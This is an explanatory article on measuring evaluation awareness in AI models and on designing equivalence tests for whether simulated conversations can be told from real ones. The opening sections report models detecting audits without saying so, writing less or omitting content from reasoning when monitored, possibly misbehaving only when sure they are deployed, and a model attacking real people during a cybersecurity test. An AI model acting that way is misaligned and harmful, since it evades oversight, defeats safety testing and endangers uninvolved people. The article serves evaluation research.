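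Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. They tried the rewriting method and another that runs the target inside real agent software such as Claude Code. With either method, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, even though the task was the same. The older models in Souly and colleagues' study were close to chance in a similar comparison. The two studies used different simulations and real sessions, but the results suggest that a simulation realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

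An audit can also become more realistic by testing less. GPT-5.5's audits followed their instructions less closely, with their score for this falling from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the win rate also rose among audits that stayed close to their instructions, so this drift doesn't explain all of the gain.

A win rate can also be too high. In another version of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the audits over real conversations 66% of the time before the rewriting and 83% afterwards. Ahlqvist and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it moved the audits further from being indistinguishable from real conversations. For a safety tester, this error is less worrying than a win rate that is too low, because Haiku tended to mistake the audits for real conversations.

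### Why zero suspicion is the wrong target

Models sometimes suspect they are being tested when they are in deployment, so testers should compare the rate of suspicion in their tests with the rate in deployment. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 20% of tests and 20% of real conversations. Its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real conversations, and any extra caution it causes will appear equally often in both. Another model voices suspicion in only 5% of tests, but that is ten times its rate of 0.5% in real conversations.

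Clues from the task should also be judged against deployment. Souly and colleagues point out that companies probably don't yet use models for some of the high-stakes work in their test scenarios, so a model may reasonably suspect a test. If companies did give models such work, it would arouse similar suspicion in deployment, so the tests would still be representative.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this kind of baseline. Another language model, acting as a judge, counted how often Beam, an open-weight model, voiced suspicion that it was being tested, both on the company's safety tests and on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The rates were similar except on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. On those tests, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, and the judge could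 count this as awareness of a test. Reflection AI thinks that saying so may help Beam resist jailbreaks, so pushing the rate down to the baseline could make the model less safe.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. In replications of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said the situation wasn't real.

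The latest figures are much higher. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Without a matching rate for deployment, this rate doesn't show how well the model can tell testing from deployment.

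### Suspicion that a model doesn't voice

A model that rarely voices suspicion may still suspect that it is being tested. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the audits reduced Claude Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. But when asked to compare transcripts, the model still rated the audit as less realistic 89% of the time. The researchers describe voiced suspicion as a lower limit on the model's awareness, and its ability to spot audits when prompted as probably closer to an upper limit.

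Monitoring a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. The same article says AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to.

Some test procedures also remove signs of suspicion without making the test more realistic. In Petri, the auditor can rewind a conversation when the target says it is in a test, and try again. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the final attempt as well as averages that include the abandoned ones. In a separate set of audits for dangerous behaviour, Reflection AI dropped those in which the model seemed aware of being tested. Dropping them makes sense if suspicion invalidates an audit, but the remaining audits may include some where the model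 was aware but didn't say so.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can reveal some suspicions it would not otherwise mention, but only if it answers honestly. Because GPT-5.4's answers changed so much with the wording of the questions, anyone interpreting a score of 0.5 on Li and colleagues' benchmark would also need to check that the questions suited the model.

### What would count as a pass?

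None of these studies states an equivalence margin. Li and colleagues report how far models are from chance but don't say what distance would be acceptable. Souly and colleagues accept 62% as near chance, and Ahlqvist and colleagues report improvements on earlier audits. Reflection AI calls most of Beam's suspicion rates consistent with the deployment baseline but doesn't say how large a difference would be inconsistent.

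Li and colleagues' benchmark is large enough to support a fairly strict margin. If a model's true AUROC were 0.5 and the transcripts were independent, it would have about an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.06. But choosing different questions changed AUROC by up to 0.08, and harmonisation changed it by 0.03 to 0.07. A tester could therefore turn a fail into a pass by choosing the weaker method. To prevent this, the tester would need to set the questions, corrections and margin in advance.

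Comparing rates of voiced suspicion takes more data when those rates are low. If a model voices suspicion in 5% of cases in both tests and deployment, showing that the two rates are within two percentage points would take about 2,000 transcripts from each.

Even a strict margin on AUROC could miss the most dangerous case. Suppose 5% of real sessions contain something no simulation can reproduce, and the model can't tell the other 95% from tests. Its AUROC would be 0.525, well within a margin of 0.06. If it misbehaved only when certain it was in deployment, it would behave well in every test and could misbehave in one real session out of 20. Souly and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their results, because a model might sabotage research only when very confident that nobody would catch it.

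Testers can also ask whether awareness changes what the model does, because its ability to spot tests matters much less if it doesn't. Anthropic looked for awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found it connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. One way to estimate the effect is to suppress the awareness and repeat the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment that did this by altering a model's activations, which made the model behave more as it does in deployment.

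## How would a sound test be designed from start to finish?

Suppose a phone company wants to try out its support assistant on simulated customers. A team first has to show that trained support staff can't tell the simulated customers' chats from real ones. The team should make every decision about this test before anyone reads a chat.

### The claim

"The chats are indistinguishable" is too vague to test. A testable version is that trained staff at this company, shown a real chat and one from version 3 of the simulator, pick the real one between 45% and 55% of the time on average.

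This test doesn't measure how well the assistant will serve real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people, and they pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. Staff reading single chats might never notice these differences, so the company would need a separate test with real customers.

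The team draws both kinds of chat at random and pairs them by topic, but not by length, because the simulator should also produce chats of realistic length. Qi and colleagues matched planted bugs to real ones by the size of the code change. This kept judges from using size as a clue, but it also means the result can't show whether the planted bugs were a realistic size.

### The observers and their task

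The claim is about trained staff, so the team picks judges at random from the people who answer chats. Each judge starts with 20 practice pairs and is told the correct answers, because feedback can improve judges quickly.

A yes/no test would need real chats as a baseline. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), people judged the customer to be human in 80.0% of real retail chats and 80.4% of simulated ones. But the study had only 87 conversations from three sources, too few to show that the two rates are within five points of each other. With rates near 80%, that takes at least 350 independent judgments for each type of chat, even if the observed rates are identical.

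The team chooses a 2AFC test, in which a judge's overall tendency to say "real" can't affect the score. It puts the real chat on the left in half the pairs, because judges can also favour a side. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 700 pairs in both orders and chose the left-hand patch both times in 158 of them.

Staff have to choose even when they are unsure, and then rate their confidence. In *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how AI agents find tools, three colleagues of the researchers compared conversations, and the analysis left out the pairs they marked "not sure". Leaving out such pairs can greatly change the result. A judge who recognises one pair in ten and is unsure about the rest would score 55% if they had to guess on those, but 100% if the unsure answers didn't count.

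### The measure and the margin

The team names accuracy as its main measure. It sets a margin of five percentage points either side of 50% because, in an earlier exercise, staff could tell apart real chats from two of the company's call centres about 54% of the time.

If the team names one measure in advance, it can't choose a favourable one later. Both of Qi and colleagues' judges passed on the main measure. On a supplementary measure, an AUROC for the same comparisons, Claude's interval reached 0.553, just over the limit.

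A distance from 50% is hard to interpret without an interval. *MIMESIS* (2026) scores simulators by how far a judge's accuracy is from 50% in either direction. This distance can't be negative, so random error can only increase it for a perfect simulator. With 100 judgments, a perfect simulator would average about four percentage points from 50%.

### The controls

For a positive control, the team needs simulated chats with a fairly subtle flaw. An earlier version of the simulator may do. In *TRACER* (2026), a paper about a customer simulator, annotators picked out the real customer more than 98% of the time against general-purpose models, 61.8% against a partly trained version of that simulator and 49.5% against the finished one. The partly trained version is the most informative control, because the 61.8% result shows that the annotators could detect a modest difference.

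The team gives each judge three pairs that include a version staff detected about 65% of the time in a pilot. If 98 judges do as well in the main test, the team has about a 95% chance of showing that the judges' accuracy on these pairs is above 55%.

The negative control pairs real chats with other real chats. The team runs one chat in each pair through the software that exports and anonymises the simulated chats, then asks judges to pick the one that wasn't processed. If they pick it more often than chance would predict, the software is leaving a clue, such as a missing timestamp. With three of these pairs per judge, the team has about a 90% chance of noticing a clue that lets judges be right 60% of the time. The team mixes both kinds of control in random order among the main pairs and doesn't tell the judges which pairs are controls.

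### What repeated judgments do to the sample size

With a margin of five points, the equivalence test needs 857 independent trials to have an 80% chance of passing a perfect simulator. Asking 857 people for one judgment each is impractical, so each judge will compare 15 main pairs.

Answers from the same judge tend to be correlated, because some judges are better than others. Suppose each answer has variance v and any two answers from one judge have correlation ρ. The total of m independent answers would have variance mv. The correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers, so the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

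design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 15 answers per judge and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7. The team therefore needs 857 × 1.7, or about 1,460 judgments, so it must recruit 98 judges. The table shows the alternatives at the same correlation.

| Pairs per judge | Design effect | Judgments needed | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 857 | 857 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1,029 | 206 |
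| 15 | 1.7 | 1,457 | 98 |
| 30 | 2.45 | 2,100 | 70 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 5,100 | 51 |

Each extra pair per judge improves precision less than the one before. With fewer than 43 judges, the test could not reach the required precision, however many pairs each judge read.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between each judge's answers can greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are few judges. In *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), four annotators made 312 judgments about real and simulated users of coding agents. If they shared the work equally, this correlation would give a design effect of 4.85, making the 312 judgments worth about 64 independent ones. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people made 1,741 judgments of online discussions, about seven each. With the same correlation, those would be worth about 1,340 independent judgments.

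The customer-simulator paper's 49.5% may have the same problem. If it came from 500 independent judgments, its 90% interval would be about 46% to 53%, which would pass with a five-point margin. But if five annotators had made 100 judgments each, a correlation of about 0.005 between judgments by the same annotator would extend the interval below 45%.

Judgments of the same chat are also correlated, because some chats are easier to judge than others. The phone company has plenty of chats, so the team uses a new pair for every judgment.

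If staff are really right 52% of the time, the chance of passing falls from 80% to about 54%, and getting back to 80% would take nearly 200 judges. Christensen gives a more extreme example from food testing, in which 100 tasters have a 96% chance of passing identical products but a 38% chance of passing products they can tell apart a fifth of the time, which is well below the third that the test tolerates. The phone company can provide 98 judges, so the team goes ahead knowing that it may not get a clear answer.

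### The main analysis

Staff pick the real chat in 757 of 1,470 main pairs, or 51.5%. The team treats each judge's score out of 15 as one data point, which allows for any correlation within a judge's answers. The 98 scores have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 17/√98, or 1.7 points. The 90% interval, 48.7% to 54.3%, lies inside the margin.

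This precaution can change the verdict. If 772 of 1,470 answers were correct (52.5%), treating all the answers as independent would give an interval of 50.4% to 54.7%, which passes. The correct interval would be 49.7% to 55.3%, which does not pass.

### Judges who always succeed

An average near chance can hide a few experts. If five of the 98 judges were always right and the rest guessed, the expected average would be 52.6%, and the test could easily pass. Those five alone would also produce a correlation of about 0.05. Christensen points out that a standard similarity test concerns the population's average, not individuals.

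The chance-corrected beta-binomial model describes this situation. Each judge has some probability D of detecting the difference in a pair and guesses otherwise, so

judge's accuracy = D + ½(1 − D)

D varies between judges according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The model estimates its mean, μ, and its spread, γ. All judges detect the difference equally often when γ is 0, while some nearly always detect it and the rest almost never do when γ is close to 1. The five experts would correspond to a μ of 0.05 and a γ of 1. *Beta-binomial and chance-corrected beta-binomial models for over-dispersed binomial data*, a manual page for the sensR software that fits this model, describes a test of whether allowing a spread improves the fit. According to the page, the p-values are probably a little too large, so the test may miss a small spread.

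An experiment in *sensory difference tests overdispersion and warm up* found no spread within a group of more sensitive judges or within a less sensitive group, but a significant spread across the two groups combined. After a warm-up improved the less sensitive group, the combined group no longer showed a significant spread, which is another reason to include practice pairs.

The chance-corrected model assumes that nobody is reliably worse than chance. But staff who mistake slang for a sign of a real customer might be, and their low scores could offset the experts' high ones, leaving the average at exactly 50%. The ordinary beta-binomial model describes accuracy directly, so it allows for judges who are worse than chance.

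To find individual experts, the team gives everyone who scored at least 12 out of 15 another 30 pairs and looks for scores of at least 21. The retest is needed because a judge who is right 80% of the time would average 12 on the first test, but one or two of 98 guessers would also score at least 12. On the retest, a guesser has a 2% chance of reaching 21, while the 80% judge has a 94% chance. Even if none of the 98 people tested turns out to be an expert, up to about 3% of the company's staff could be.

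### Stopping early

If the team stops the test as soon as the answer is clear, each check gives a bad simulator another chance to pass by luck. Checking the ordinary 90% interval after every 20 judges, and stopping the first time it fits inside the margin, would roughly double the risk of a false pass.

ISO has a standard for forced-choice tests that lets researchers decide after every answer whether to declare a difference, declare no meaningful difference or continue. ISO confirmed it again in February 2026. The method compares how well two accuracies, such as 50% and 55%, explain the answers so far. With a 5% risk of each kind of error, it stops when one explains them 19 times as well as the other. In a 2AFC test, this gives two lines for the number of correct answers after n trials:

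no meaningful difference: 0.525n − 14.7 or fewer

difference: 0.525n + 14.7 or more

After 400 answers, the researchers would stop if 195 or fewer were correct, or if 225 or more were. If the judges were guessing, the test would end after about 530 answers on average, compared with about 1,080 for a fixed-size test with the same error risks.

These lines test only whether staff are right too often. To cover both sides of the margin, the team would also need mirror-image lines for 45%. The lines also assume independent answers, so they don't suit a test in which each judge gives 15 answers.

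E-values handle both problems. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis and averages at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. It works like the money held by someone who starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that don't favour them. If the hypothesis is true, they have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so the team can check the e-value after every judge and reject the hypothesis if it reaches 20.

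To test the hypothesis that average accuracy is 55% or more, the team could start at 1 and multiply by this factor for each judge:

1 + 1.6 × (0.55 − judge's share of right answers)

A judge who gets 6 of 15 right multiplies the e-value by 1.24, and one who gets 9 right multiplies it by 0.92. If average accuracy is 55% or more, this factor averages at most 1, however correlated each judge's answers are. A second e-value tests the hypothesis that average accuracy is 45% or less. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, take the smaller of two such e-values as the evidence for equivalence.

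If staff were guessing, each e-value would typically take about 70 judges to reach 20, and the slower one might well need more than the 98 in the fixed design. But a team without a clear result can recruit more judges and keep multiplying, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains. An ordinary equivalence test allows this only if the team planned for it from the start.

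### What a Bayesian analysis adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the data. If the team treats all accuracies as equally plausible beforehand, its result implies a probability of about 98% that the average accuracy lies between 45% and 55%. Managers often mistake a p-value for this kind of probability. The company can also weigh the probability against the consequences of a mistake. A version of the model that allows for differences between judges can estimate how many staff are right more than, say, 60% of the time.

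The team can update the probability at any point, but stopping when the probability looks good still raises the rate of false passes. If regulators or customers need a guarantee about that rate, the team should simulate the whole procedure, including its stopping rule.

Another Bayesian method, the Bayes factor, compares the hypothesis that accuracy is exactly 50% with an alternative. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence for exactly 50%, but it depends heavily on the alternative. The team's data favour exactly 50% by about 16 to 1 over an alternative in which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, but by about 1.6 to 1 if the alternative covers only 45% to 55%. The team doesn't need to show that accuracy is exactly 50%, so the probability that it is inside the margin is more useful.

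### Three verdicts instead of pass and fail

The result is "equivalent" if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, "different by more than the margin" if the whole interval lies outside it, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Right answers out of 1,470 | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 757 (51.5%) | 48.7–54.3% | Equivalent |
| 772 (52.5%) | 49.7–55.3% | Undecided |
| 867 (59.0%) | 56.2–61.7% | Different by more than the margin |
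| 588 (40.0%) | 37.3–42.7% | Different by more than the margin |

In the last row, the simulated customers seem more real to staff than the real ones do.

An "equivalent" verdict counts only if the controls worked. If staff can't detect the flawed simulator, the verdict becomes "undecided". If they can pick out real chats by how the chats were processed, the team has to fix the problem and repeat the test with new judges.

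With a margin of five points either side of 50%, Wu and colleagues' result would be undecided. Annotators took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. Wu and colleagues call the two "generally indistinguishable" because the interval includes 50%, but it also includes 41%, which would mean that annotators picked the real user 59% of the time.

The team's report could read: "After practice with feedback, 98 trained support staff picked the real chat over one from simulator version 3 in 51.5% of 1,470 pairs (90% interval 48.7% to 54.3%). This is within the five-point margin we set in advance. The same staff picked the real chat 66% of the time against a flawed version of the simulator."

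The team should add that its data would support any margin above 4.3 points. Koobs and Koning argue that regulators should generally ask for this figure instead of a verdict at a fixed margin. They cite critics who object that data always pass a margin calculated this way, and that an identical repeat of the study would meet the same margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the figure is still a valid upper limit on the true difference, and that decision-makers need such a limit. The phone company has to decide yes or no, so it has good reason to keep its fixed margin and publish the 4.3-point figure as well.

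### A real difference inside the margin

A larger study might find a real difference that is smaller than the margin. This can't happen with 98 judges, because the interval is 5.6 points wide and won't fit between 50% and 55%. With 200 judges, an accuracy of 52.5% would give an interval of 50.5% to 54.5%. The verdict would be "equivalent", but the team should also say that staff can tell the chats apart slightly better than chance, and avoid the word "indistinguishable".

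The company should then look for the cause, starting with the pairs that staff judged correctly and confidently. If simulated customers thank the assistant a little too often, the company may decide this is harmless. But it matters a great deal if they never lose their temper, even if staff seldom notice, because the assistant will have to deal with angry people.

The company should also consider whether anyone will see the chats in bulk. If the evidence from each chat is independent, someone who correctly judges 52.5% of single pairs would be correct about 73% of the time when comparing a set of 100 real chats with a set of 100 simulated ones. If the team changes the simulator to remove the difference, it needs a new test with new chats and judges.

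### Errors and remedies

| Common error | Design feature that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Taking a non-significant difference as proof of sameness | An equivalence test with a margin set in advance |
| Planning only for a perfect imitation | A sample size that allows for a small true difference |
| Treating one judge's answers as independent | A design effect in planning and one score per judge in the analysis |
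| Confusing a lean towards one answer with ability | A 2AFC test with both orders equally common |
| Leaving out "not sure" answers | A forced choice followed by a confidence rating |
| Using judges who would miss any difference | A positive control with a subtle flaw |
| Letting formatting give away the source | A real-versus-real negative control |
| Overlooking a few expert judges | A model of differences between judges and a retest of top scorers |
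| Passing an imitation that judges find too convincing | A lower limit as well as an upper one |
| Choosing the most favourable measure afterwards | One main measure named in advance |
| Stopping when the result looks good | Sequential boundaries or e-values |
| Treating an inconclusive result as a pass or a fail | A separate "undecided" verdict |
| Claiming more than the test covered | A verdict that names the judges, the material and the version tested |
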